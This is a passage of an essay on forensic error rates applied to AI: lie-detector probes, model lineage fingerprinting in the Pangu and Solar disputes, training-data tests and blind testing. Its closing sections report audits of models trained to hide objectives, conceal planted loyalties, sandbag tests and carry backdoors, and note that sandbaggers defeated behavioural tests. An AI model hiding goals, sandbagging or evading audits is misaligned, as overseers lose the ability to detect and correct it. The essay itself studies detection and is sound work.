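In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a US federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude the results of a brain-scan lie detector that had done well in the laboratory. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist charged with health care fraud, wanted to show the jury scans that, according to the company that performed them, indicated he was telling the truth about his billing.

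Published studies had reported high accuracy for the technique, but their subjects were volunteers who lied because researchers had asked them to, often about a mock theft, and had little to lose if caught. Nobody knew the error rate for people facing prison. When one scan indicated that Semrau was being deceptive, the company's expert blamed fatigue and scanned him again, a departure from the company's own research. The expert conceded that the results couldn't show whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully.

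Lie detectors for AI have a similar problem. They perform best on models that were instructed to lie, and their performance often drops when models lie for other reasons. AI researchers can close this gap more easily because they can make their own test cases, and a court could reasonably expect them to have done so.

*Semrau* also shows that which error rate matters depends on who is offering the evidence. Semrau wanted to prove his honesty, so the court needed to know how often liars pass the test. When a developer argues that a model was honest because a probe did not flag deception, the court likewise needs to know how often the probe misses it. At the strictest threshold in *AgentDecept*, the probe missed 81% of the deceptive runs.

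### What a published error rate must specify

An opponent should be able to recalculate the rate and judge whether it applies to the case. For that, a report needs to state:

- how many true positives and true negatives the researchers tested, and how many of each the method called positive, negative or inconclusive;
- whether they counted tokens, turns, sessions or models, with the same unit for both rates;
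- the threshold, and the data they used to set it;
- how they knew the right answers, including what they counted as a lie;
- how many of the cases were independent, with a confidence limit that reflects that number;
- how much the rates varied between examiners, models and tasks;
- how the test cases differed from the case in dispute.

A suitable statement for a concealment probe might be: "We tested 300 independently written coding sessions in which this version of the model concealed nothing. The probe flagged none of them, so its false positive rate per session is below 1% with 95% confidence. It flagged 45 of 100 sessions in which model organisms hid an action from the user, and returned no inconclusive results. We fixed the threshold beforehand on other sessions. All sessions had 20 turns or fewer, and we have not tested the probe on concealment that arose without deliberate training."

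The developer's expert could then point out that the disputed session ran for 200 turns, and ask the auditor to repeat the test on sessions of that length.

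## From a match to a conclusion about origin or training data

A method can have a low error rate and still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose a developer searches a public repository of 10,000 models for copies of its own model. Ten of them derive from it, and the test has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. The test will flag 9 of the 10 derived models and about 100 of the 9,990 others. Only 9 of the 109 flagged models, or about 8%, are derivatives.

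### Likelihood ratios and prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if the claim is true than if a stated alternative is true. In this search, a match has a probability of 0.90 if a model derives from the developer's and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 90. The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before anyone considers the match, here 10 to 9,990. Multiplying the two gives the odds afterwards:

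posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds = 90 × 10/9,990 ≈ 0.09, or about 1 to 11

Now suppose the developer tests only one model, a rival company's, because a former employee of that company says it copied the developer's model. If that testimony makes the prior odds even, the same match raises them to 90 to 1, a probability of about 99%. The examiner can measure the likelihood ratio, but the prior odds depend on the rest of the case.

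In the search, a matching model has a 92% chance of being unrelated, even though only 1% of unrelated models match. Inferring from the 1% rate that a matching model has a 99% chance of being derived is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability that an unrelated model matches with the probability that a matching model is unrelated. The FBI's figure of one false match in 2,500 for bullet lead was easy to misread in the same way.

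*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's answers to multiple-choice questions. It selects questions that the source model consistently gets wrong, whatever the order of the options, and on which unrelated models seldom choose the same wrong answer. One demonstration used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the source. On 40 randomly chosen questions, a fine-tuned version of it agreed with the source 32 times and an unrelated model 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the fine-tuned version agreed 39 times and the unrelated model 10 times. Shared mistakes are better evidence of origin than shared right answers because unrelated models also tend to give the right answers.

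Across 770 pairs of models, the test had 87.8% sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 88. In the search of 10,000 models, it would return roughly 9 true matches and 100 false ones.

### Which models to compare against

A likelihood ratio also depends on the relevant population, the set of alternative sources against which a match must be judged. If a witness saw a very tall man leave a building, this is useful evidence against a tall suspect, unless the people in the building were mostly basketball players. In a lineage dispute, the relevant population is the models that might resemble the disputed model without being derived from the alleged source. Many of these will share the disputed model's architecture, much of its training data and standard training recipes.

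In a Korean dispute over Upstage's Solar Open 100B, Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* re-examined the company's own accusation that Solar was derived from the Chinese model GLM. It added a control, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is related to neither model. Phi's LayerNorm parameters had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with those of both Solar and GLM. Solar and GLM averaged 0.95 between corresponding layers and 0.94 between non-corresponding ones. A score that nearly every pair reaches has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is not evidence of derivation.

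The scores are high because LayerNorm parameters are mostly positive numbers of similar size. For example, the list (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rises and the list (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) falls, but their cosine similarity is 0.99 because both point mainly in the direction (1, 1, 1). Subtracting each list's average removes this shared direction and lowers the similarity to −1. When Sionic AI made this correction, Solar and GLM scored about 0.01, much like Phi. GLM and INTELLECT-3, which was fine-tuned from GLM, still scored about 1.0.

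By then the accusation, which Ko Suk-hyun of Sionic AI made on 1 January 2026, had already collapsed. Upstage opened its training records at a public session on 2 January. Ko apologised the next day, saying he had thought it right to raise the matter quickly, before further cross-checking, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The control comparison needed only published weights, so Ko could have run it before posting.

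### The case against Pangu

Six months earlier, a group calling itself HonestAGI had accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative blocks in each layer and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. The group alleged "upcycling", which means starting such a model from the weights of an ordinary one and then continuing to train it.

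This accusation rested on a more careful method than Ko's. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, looked at the four matrices of weights that each layer uses for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to one another. The matrices are known as query, key, value and output. The method has four steps:

1. For each matrix in each layer, calculate the standard deviation of its weights, which measures how widely they are spread.
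2. Put the standard deviations in order of layer, giving one curve for each of the four kinds of matrix.
3. Rescale each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only its shape matters.
4. Correlate each curve with the corresponding curve from the other model, stretching the shorter one if the models have different numbers of layers.

Suppose the standard deviations of the weights in a four-layer model are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04, and those in another are 0.04, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.08. Each value in the second model is twice the corresponding value in the first, so the correlation is 1, even if no weight in one model resembles its counterpart in the other. The method reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers for each kind of matrix. This makes it less sensitive to further training, but also makes unrelated models more likely to look alike.

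The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927 (0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output). In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Yoon and colleagues also checked models with known parents, including one that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and found that the curves kept their shape.

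Huawei's research division replied on 5 July 2025, a day after the accusation, that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The analysis disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder noted that an archived copy was still available.

Pangu's score of 0.927 is well above the background range of 0.3 to 0.7, but it is close to the highest scores within the Qwen family, which should have made the accusers more cautious. Models of different sizes from one company usually share a training recipe but not weights. If a shared recipe can produce a score of 0.9, the examiner needs to know how often models from different companies score that high.

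### What other unrelated models score

In *Who Built This Model?* (August 2026), Chen, Shang and Liu published scores that help to answer this. They applied HonestAGI's method to 27 pairs of models from different developers, 10 pairs of different-sized models from the same series, and 20 pairs in which one model was a fine-tuned version of the other. They also tested AWM, a method that pairs up the most similar layers and compares their attention weights more directly.

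| Relationship | Pairs | Standard-deviation curves | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different developers | 27 | 0.482–0.956 | 0.0003–0.0084 |
| Same series, different size | 10 | 0.566–0.986 | 0.0007–0.6665 |
| Fine-tuned from the other model | 20 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.997–1.000 |

Fifteen of the 27 unrelated pairs scored above 0.7, and five scored at least 0.927. Meta's Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's 7B model scored 0.956. Two sizes of Llama 2 scored 0.984, although they can't simply share weights, because their matrices have different dimensions.

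Five of the 27 unrelated pairs (18.5%) scored as high as Pangu and Qwen. Even if every upcycled model scored that high, the likelihood ratio would be only roughly 5.4 (1/0.185). Someone who had put the odds of copying at 1 to 20 would then raise them to about 1 to 4. That justifies further investigation, but it falls well short of the "compelling evidence" that Yoon and colleagues announced.

The 19% is uncertain because the 27 pairs involve only eight models. All five high-scoring pairs include either DeepSeek's model or Mistral's, so one or two unusual models could account for the result. One pair may also be wrongly labeled as unrelated. Llama 2 and DeepSeek's model, the highest-scoring pair, also scored 0.38 on a third fingerprint, HuRef, on which no other unrelated pair exceeded 0.09. Without that pair, the share falls to 4 of 26. All eight models have 6 to 8 billion parameters, whereas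 Pangu has 72 billion. A better comparison would use independently trained mixture-of-experts models of about Pangu's size and age.

The fine-tuned pairs also complicate the accusation, because all 20 scored at least 0.997 and 0.927 would be strikingly low for an ordinary fine-tune. Much longer training might explain the gap, since Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. If so, the fine-tuned pairs can't show what score to expect, and there are very few documented cases of upcycling followed by so much training.

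AWM leaves a much wider gap between related and unrelated models. Its highest score for models from different developers was 0.0084, and its lowest for a fine-tuned pair was 0.997. Chen and colleagues classify Mistral's 7B model and its mixture-of-experts model Mixtral as different sizes from one series, but the pair scored 0.67, while no other such pair exceeded 0.09. This suggests that Mixtral may have started from the 7B model's weights. If so, the pair is a much closer parallel to the alleged upcycling than any fine-tuned pair, and an AWM score for Pangu and Qwen would be far more informative than the 0.927.

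HonestAGI also compared the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer, and found that Pangu's curves closely resembled Qwen's. Its control was a single pair of Qwen models whose curves differed. The group concluded from this that the chance of such similarity between independent models was "extremely low", but one dissimilar pair can't establish how rare such similarity is.

### Why a correlation's p-value doesn't help

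Yoon and colleagues assessed the statistical significance of their correlations with p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some null hypothesis is true, so everything depends on what the null hypothesis is. The standard test converts a correlation r across n layers into:

t = r × √((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

A correlation of 0.927 across Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers gives a t-statistic of 16.8 and a p-value far below 10⁻¹⁸, which may seem like overwhelming evidence of copying.

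But the null hypothesis here is that the two curves are unrelated and each layer's value varies independently of its neighbours. The curves of real models follow trends from the first layer to the last, and models with similar architectures and training may follow similar trends. The heights of two unrelated children, measured every year from age 2 to 15, will also correlate almost perfectly because both children grow. The tiny p-value rules out coincidence between two patternless lists of numbers, but it does not suggest that one model was copied from the other.

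The same formula gives a t of 17.9 for Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's model. By this standard, the case that DeepSeek copied Llama would be about as strong as the case against Huawei.

### A test of independent training

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, February 2025) shows how to calculate a p-value for the right null hypothesis, that two models started from independent random weights. The method relies on the fact that the order of the hidden units within a layer is arbitrary. If we swap the third unit with the seventh, along with all their connections, the model computes exactly what it did before. Since training starts from random weights, the units could just as easily have ended up in any other order.

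An examiner can therefore make copies of one model with its units shuffled and compare each copy with the other model. If the two models are independent, the original and its shuffled copies are what statisticians call exchangeable, so the original is no more likely than any copy to be the closest match. If the original is a closer match than all 99 shuffled copies, the p-value is 1/100. If one model derives from the other, the original should be a much closer match than the copies, because fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in the same positions.

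A faster version pairs each unit in one model with its most similar counterpart in the other, then checks whether the units pair up in their original order. Units from independent models would do so once in 24 comparisons if each model had four units, and once in 3.6 million if each had ten. Real layers have thousands of units, so the p-value for a derived model can be too small for a computer to represent in its usual number format.

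Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and a mathematics model trained on another 750 billion tokens. The p-values for the other 141 pairs were spread out, as they should be if the models are independent.

The p-value is exact, so the examiner can set the false positive rate by choosing a threshold. In the search of 10,000 models, a threshold of 0.01 would still produce about 100 false matches. A threshold of one in a billion would produce almost none, and the fast version would still have caught every related pair in the study at that threshold. The prior odds then matter much less, if the test's assumptions hold.

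The researchers also checked whether a shared recipe could explain the resemblance. They trained two models with the same architecture and data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At the four points in training they tested, none of the exact tests gave a p-value below 0.06. HonestAGI's method lacks a control like this.

The guarantee depends on how one of the two models was trained, not both. A developer can therefore test a rival's model without trusting the rival's account of its training, which is very useful in a dispute. But the exact test has limits:

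- It requires both models to have the same architecture.
- A copier can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units after training, which costs almost nothing and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.
- It counts two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one learned by imitating the other's outputs.

Zhu and colleagues offer a second test for models with different architectures and for cases of deliberate evasion. It compares two sets of activations that a copier would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It would be a better starting point for a claim of upcycling, which changes the architecture. Its output behaved like a p-value on the 141 independent pairs, but nobody has proved that it must, so its error rate needs measuring, like that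 of any other method.

### A tool that can decline to answer

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that checks a model's lineage by sampling its weights and comparing them with those of 37 well-known base models. The tool combines standard-deviation curves with three other signals, including direct comparison of sampled weights, and converts the result into a probability. It reports a match at 0.90 or above, and suggestive but inconclusive evidence between 0.50 and 0.90.

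The developers designed the tool to avoid false accusations, even if it misses more derived models. In a benchmark of 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs, it found every derived model's parent and produced no false positives. The lowest probability it gave to a true parent was 0.94, and the highest it gave to an unrelated pair was 0.66.

No errors in 107 cases means a false positive rate below 2.8% with 95% confidence, if the cases are independent. They aren't, because the benchmark uses the same 21 models repeatedly. Twenty-one models can form only ten pairs that share no model, and ten error-free trials would give an upper bound of 26%. That bound is probably too pessimistic, but the 107 cases are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. The 13 successes likewise show only that the tool's sensitivity is above 79%, with 95% confidence.

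A scan can compare a model with dozens of candidates. At a false positive rate of 1% per comparison, an unrelated model tested against 37 candidates would have up to a 31% chance of matching at least one, if the errors were independent. A user who receives a match needs the error rate for the whole scan.

The tool prints the scores of unrelated pairs beside each result. Bin Adil and Aamir say they learned to do this from the Pangu dispute, in which people argued for days about a score of 0.927 before comparing it with the 0.3 to 0.7 range for unrelated pairs. The practice is sound, but it helps only if the pairs come from the relevant population, and the pairs that Chen's team tested suggest that the 0.3 to 0.7 range was too low.

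### What a missing match means

The models that Bin Adil and Aamir examined included SOLAR-10.7B, which is older than the model in the Korean dispute. Its developers built it by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and they documented which model they started from. The tool returned "NO_MATCH", with a note that the numbers of layers differed. The note is accurate, but "Not tested" would have been a clearer label, because a reader could easily take "NO_MATCH" to mean that the tool had compared the models and found them unrelated.

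A missing match also has a likelihood ratio. If a test has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, a derived model fails to match 10% of the time and an unrelated one 99% of the time. The ratio is about 0.1, so a missing match should cut the odds of derivation roughly tenfold. But this applies only to the kinds of derivation on which researchers measured the sensitivity. If the test can't detect a particular kind, models derived that way fail to match about as often as unrelated ones, and a missing match barely changes the odds.

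Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's outputs, is the most important case that weight comparisons miss. The new model starts from its own random weights, so it has no inherited weights to detect. A company accused of distilling a rival's model could therefore truthfully report that a weight comparison found no match, even if the accusation were correct.

A developer's failure to document a model's parent is weak evidence of concealment, because the omission is common. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, document no parent, according to figures that Bin Adil and Aamir cite.

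### Testing whether a model trained on a particular work

Authors who suspect that a developer trained on their books have a harder problem, because the books would be a tiny part of the training data and may leave no clearly identifiable trace in the model. Membership tests look for statistical signs that a particular text was in the training data. The simplest test measures how much probability the model gives to each token of the text, since models usually predict text better if they have trained on it.

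Suppose a model gives the tokens of a novel an average probability of 0.40. The novel's author needs to know what that average would have been if the model hadn't trained on the novel. The ideal null model would have the same architecture, the same random initialization and the same training data without that book. Normally no such model exists, and the author can't make one.

The developer could retrain the model, but with the formula that *The Dead Salmons* uses for random networks, a single retrained model can't give a p-value below 1/2. Reaching 0.05 would take 19 retrained models, all scoring lower than the original, and nobody is going to pay to retrain a large commercial model that many times.

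Authors therefore have to use substitutes. They might compare the novel with other books, but the novel may be more predictable than those books, perhaps because it follows genre conventions or reviewers have quoted it widely. They might choose books published after the developer stopped collecting data, which the model can't have trained on. But newer books mention different events and use different phrases, so a test can appear to detect training data when it is only detecting a book's age.

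Another developer's model is also a poor control, because it may have trained on the same novel or may be worse at predicting fiction in general. Each of these comparisons can yield a very small p-value. As in the Pangu case, the p-value would test whether two groups of numbers differ, but the dispute is about why they differ.

#### Using randomness as a control

Authors can avoid this problem if they plan ahead. An author can generate 1,000 random sentences of the same form, include one chosen at random in the published work, and keep the other 999 private. If the developer didn't train on the work, the published sentence is no more likely than any of the others to receive the highest probability from the model. If it ranks first, the p-value is 1/1,000. The unpublished sentences serve the same purpose as the shuffled copies in the independence test, because the author chose the published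 sentence at random.

Some works already contain usable randomness. If the compiler of a set of exam questions put them in an arbitrary order, an examiner can check whether the model gives that order a higher probability than shuffled versions. The test is unreliable if the questions get harder as they go along, because a model might then assign the published order a higher probability without having been trained on it. Most novels and news articles lack this kind of randomness because their words are in a particular order for a reason.

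A planted sentence also proves only that the model trained on a text containing it. If another website copied the page, the developer may have collected the copy without ever visiting the author's site.

### What verbatim extraction adds

Extraction is usually more persuasive because it doesn't depend on small differences in probability. An examiner gives the model the opening of a passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. If the model reproduces several hundred words of an unusual text, it is very hard to believe that the match arose by chance.

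A match is stronger evidence that a model trained on a passage when the passage is hard to predict. If a model that had never trained on the passage gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, the probability that it would produce 50 correct tokens in a row would be 0.5^50, or about one in a quadrillion. If the passage were a standard legal disclaimer and each token had a probability of 0.9, the probability would be 0.9^50, or about one in 200. An examiner who tried 1,000 such disclaimers could expect about five matches from a model that had trained on none of them.

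A report that text was extracted from a model should include the number of attempts and the passages the model failed to reproduce, as well as those it reproduced. It should also include the prompts, since a prompt that contains much of the passage makes the rest easier to predict. The examiner needs to rule out web search, because a product that looks up the text and copies it may not have the text stored in its weights. Running the same prompts on a model trained before the work was published would be a useful control.

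Even a clean extraction doesn't identify the source of the text. A model could learn a famous speech from thousands of web pages, or the opening of a novel from a bookseller's free sample. If the model reproduces a long passage from deep inside a book, those explanations are less likely, but the developer may still have used a licensed copy. A failed extraction is only weak evidence that the text wasn't in the training data, since a model can train on a text once and be unable to reproduce any of it.

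When a dispute is about what a model can reproduce, extraction may settle it without any inference about training. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich court also treated reproduced lyrics as evidence of what the weights contained. That inference is reasonable for distinctive text, but it covers only the passages the model reproduced.

### From shared ancestry to wrongdoing

The opening summary of HonestAGI's paper goes from a correlation to "model plagiarism, copyright violation, and information fabrication". The paper later says that the model's core contributors "are probably aware of their misconduct". Each of these conclusions requires evidence that can't be found in the weights.

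| Conclusion | Additional evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The models are unusually similar | Scores for independently trained models of the same kind |
| They share ancestry | A test that can distinguish inherited weights from a shared recipe |
| One descends from the other | Release dates or saved checkpoints, and a reason to rule out a common ancestor |
| The accused company copied knowingly | Training records, messages or testimony |
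| The copying was unlawful | The licence and the applicable law |

Two models can match because they share an ancestor, even if neither developer copied from the other. Vicuna 1.5 and Code Llama both descend from Llama 2, so Zhu and colleagues count them as related, and their test gives such pairs tiny p-values. An examiner who tested only these two models might conclude that one came from the other. To avoid this mistake, the examiner has to test both against plausible common ancestors. Release dates don't remove the need for this check. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024 and Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE in June 2025, which can rule out Qwen2.5 being copied from Pangu Pro MoE but can't rule out a common ancestor.

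Copying can also affect only part of a model. Naver used a Chinese vision encoder as one component of a model, for example. A single similarity score for the whole model might understate or exaggerate partial copying, so an examiner should name the components that match and report separately on those that don't.

HonestAGI's GitHub post also cited a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's*). Huawei acknowledged that it had referenced other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The notice is good evidence of reused code but only weak evidence of reused weights, because developers often reuse published code to run models they trained themselves.

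Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made the same distinction in the Korean dispute. He argued that a team can borrow architectural ideas and the style of published code and still train a model from scratch, but not if it reuses another model's trained weights, Digital Today reported. He also cited the models' token vocabularies, which Ko had not measured. About 80,000 of Solar's 196,000 tokens, or 41%, also appear in the other model's vocabulary, whereas he said that related vocabularies usually overlap by more than 70%. The low overlap is useful evidence but not decisive, because a developer can replace the vocabulary and keep the other weights, as HonestAGI suspected Huawei of doing.

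Upstage's strongest evidence was its training logs and checkpoints. A series of checkpoints that starts from random weights and improves gradually would be hard to reconcile with a model that started from another developer's weights. Such records can also show who chose the starting weights and when, which no comparison of finished models can show.

Copying can be lawful even when a company denies it. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets other companies modify and sell a model if they keep the required notices. If Huawei had used it, the use might have been permitted, and the wrong would have been the missing attribution or a false statement that Pangu was trained from scratch. In the Korean programme, by contrast, a team could lose its place for using freely licensed weights, because the rules required it to train its own.

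## Blind testing

Most of the error rates behind likelihood ratios come from studies in which examiners knew they were being tested. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* explains, for example, that the volunteers in the second Ames study knew they were in a study because US rules on human research require it. If examiners work differently on a test than on a real case, a rate measured accurately in a study may still be wrong for the case in dispute.

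### What "blind" can mean

A forensic test can be blind in one respect and not in another. Similarly, students sitting an exam don't know the answers, but they know they are being tested and may have practised on an old paper with the same questions.

Blind testing hides the correct answer from examiners, which stops them from reading an expected result into ambiguous evidence. An auditor who has heard that a model contains a backdoor will probably find some activation that looks like one. Nearly all published studies of error rates use blind testing.

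Hiding a test from examiners prevents the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being watched. Examiners who know they are being tested might take more care than usual, which would make the measured error rate too low. They might also avoid committing themselves, which would make inconclusive results look more common than they are.

Withholding the test cases from the people who build a method prevents overfitting, in which the method is tuned to the quirks of particular cases and fails on new ones. If a researcher tries 50 versions of a probe on the same 200 transcripts and reports the best score, that score will be too high. This protection matters most for software, since only the person or AI system that chooses the probe and words the conclusion can become more cautious because of a test.

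### Houston's mock cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory independent of the police, began slipping mock cases into its routine work in 2015, starting with toxicology and adding firearms that December. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2019) that the programme had expanded to six sections, and that staff studied how evidence normally arrived in each section before creating mock cases to match.

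The laboratory's structure made blind testing easier. According to Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind*, managers stand between analysts and the police, mainly to keep irrelevant case information away from the analysts. Analysts who never speak to detectives are also less likely to notice that a case is a test.

*Preliminary Results from a Blind Testing Program in Firearms Examination* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes a program in which firearms managers create mock evidence and a separate quality division submits it. The staff fire guns that the police plan to destroy, that employees own, or that come from the laboratory's reference collection, though examiners may recognise those from the collection. They mark the bullets and cartridge cases with ultraviolet ink, which the examiner can't see, so that they can later tell which gun fired each one. Houston police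 normally enter cartridge cases into a national ballistics database before sending them to the laboratory. Mock evidence must stay out of that database, so the staff package it to look as though it has been entered.

Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, reported the results of 51 mock cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. From mid-2018 the target was one a month, about 5% of the section's output. Eleven examiners took part, and two of them had to agree on every conclusion. There were no false identifications and no false eliminations, but there were a great many inconclusives:

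| | Same gun: identified | Same gun: inconclusive | Different guns: eliminated | Different guns: inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 83 | 109 | 13 | 59 |
| Cartridge cases | 184 | 10 | 24 | 47 |

Neuman and colleagues report an inconclusive rate of 40.3%, but their denominator includes 29 items that were never fit for comparison. Without those, the rate is 225 of 529, or 42.5%. It is high partly because the staff wanted mock cases to be harder than ordinary tests and so included, for example, Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly. The rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often Houston's examiners reach inconclusive results in real cases.

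The absence of false identifications is encouraging but not very strong evidence. Examiners reached a conclusion on only 37 different-gun comparisons, and no errors in 37 independent trials would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 7.8%. Counting the inconclusives as correct lowers the limit to 2.1%, but many of the comparisons came from the same cases and so were not independent, which means neither figure is low enough to be reassuring. All 13 bullet eliminations relied on class characteristics rather than the fine marks on a bullet, so the programme gives a court little evidence about examiners' ability to eliminate a gun by those marks.

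The scoring gave the firearms section some discretion too. Its manager set the expected result in advance and reviewed the outcome, and an inconclusive result counted as satisfactory if it was technically sound. This is reasonable for quality control, but it makes "no unsatisfactory results" a weaker finding than it sounds.

Unlike a postal study, the programme tests the whole laboratory. A mock case can reveal that a clerk mislabelled an envelope or that a second examiner approved a colleague's mistake.

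### When examiners spot the test

Neuman and colleagues described the Houston examiners as "truly blind". Three years later, several of those researchers joined the psychologist Nicholas Scurich in a reanalysis, *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), which found that three of the 11 examiners had realized some items were mock samples. When they did, they were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*. If that is a relative increase, an inconclusive rate of 40% would rise to about 57%.

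The laboratory had made a game of spotting blind tests. An examiner who correctly identified a test won a gift card, and one who wrongly flagged a real case as a test paid the director, Peter Stout, a dollar. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old for the supposed case. Stout said his staff were still working out how to make bullets look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall.

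The finding fits some earlier evidence. Undark reports that firearms examiners surveyed in 2022 put their inconclusive rate in casework at about 20%, whereas the rate in studies has exceeded 50%. But the casework figure is the examiners' own estimate, and studies may use harder samples. Houston's data are more direct because the same laboratory handled the spotted and unspotted items.

They also come from only three examiners, too few to show much about the roughly 900 in the United States, as Stout acknowledges. The items that examiners recognised as tests may have been unusual in other ways, and the examiners who recognised them may answer "inconclusive" more often anyway. The Houston programme wasn't designed to separate these explanations, but an experiment could do so by telling a random half of the examiners that a case is a test.

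Max Guyll, whose study of cartridge cases is among those the reanalysis calls into question, told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions from the data. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, objected that comparing national studies with tests inside one laboratory is "comparing apples to oranges", and said the paper had quoted his testimony without important context. The journal's editor said the journal had opened an investigation after receiving concerns about the paper. Undark reported this in March 2026, and no outcome appears to be public yet. The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror, by contrast, wrote that the Houston data refute the validity of black-box studies as a whole, as researchers have conducted them. His conclusion is much too strong, because the Houston result depends on three people.

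The reanalysis also doesn't show that open tests make examiners look more accurate. PCAST had said they probably do, but in 2018 the Science Advisory Board of Washington DC's forensic laboratory objected that PCAST had cited only a psychological study and a pilot. The board pointed to a double-blind test in the Netherlands in which firearms examiners were highly accurate. Houston found no false identifications in its mock cases, so its results can't settle this argument. They do suggest that examiners who know they are being tested report inconclusive results more often, which is enough to distort an error rate that counts inconclusives as correct.

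### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic published the best-known blind exercise on a language model, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, would score highly. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to avoid revealing its objective. It also exploited some biases that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

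Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The teams knew they were being tested, though not what the answer was, and the exercise included no model without a hidden objective. They therefore had good reason to expect that something was wrong. An examiner who finds a hidden objective in every model, including those that have none, would also have passed, so the result provides no evidence about false positives. It is also weak evidence of sensitivity. Even if we treat the teams as independent trials, three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low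 as 37%, and that rate applies only to this one model.

The model was also unusually easy to investigate because its training data openly described the biases, and a team could find something close to a written answer by searching it. A developer whose model picked up an unwanted objective by accident would have no such documents.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent (*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, 2025). The agent found the objective in about 13% of attempts, and in about 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations. Researchers can measure an AI examiner's repeatability by having it restart the same case with no memory of its last attempt, which is nearly impossible with a human team.

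### Larger sets of test models

*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and doesn't admit to it when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools. Tools that worked well alone often failed to help the agent, and it did best with tools that need no access to the model's internals. An auditor who cites a good score for a probe should therefore show that investigators reach better conclusions with the probe than without it.

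The 56 models in *AuditBench* are much better evidence than one, but they share 14 planted behaviours, so they aren't 56 independent cases. Every model also has one of these behaviours. A court would want to know how often the agent flags a model that has none, and the benchmark isn't designed to measure that. The models are also public, so anyone can now tune a tool on them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) included both benign models and models that sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately did badly on tests of ability under certain conditions. One team prepared the five models, and another tried to tell them apart but couldn't do so reliably. The sandbagging models imitated weaker models well enough to defeat behavioural tests. Methods that examined the models' internals looked more promising but remained unproven.

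Further training on a single correct demonstration brought out the sandbaggers' full ability. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, so an examiner who treated improvement as proof of sandbagging would have falsely accused some of them. An exercise with only sandbagging models would not have revealed this weakness. Five models is still a very small sample, since someone tossing a coin would label all five correctly once in 32 attempts on average.

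### TrojAI and the withheld models

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, tested software for detecting backdoors, and NIST ran the evaluations. In the first round, in 2020, NIST released 1,000 image classifiers, labelled to show which half had a backdoor. Competing teams used these to build detectors, then submitted them to a NIST server, which ran them on 100 models the teams never saw.

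The classifiers identified artificial traffic signs that the organisers had placed on photographs of streets. In a backdoored model, a small coloured polygon on a sign made the model misread it. A detector had to give each model a probability of containing a backdoor, and one of NIST's scores was cross-entropy, which for each model is:

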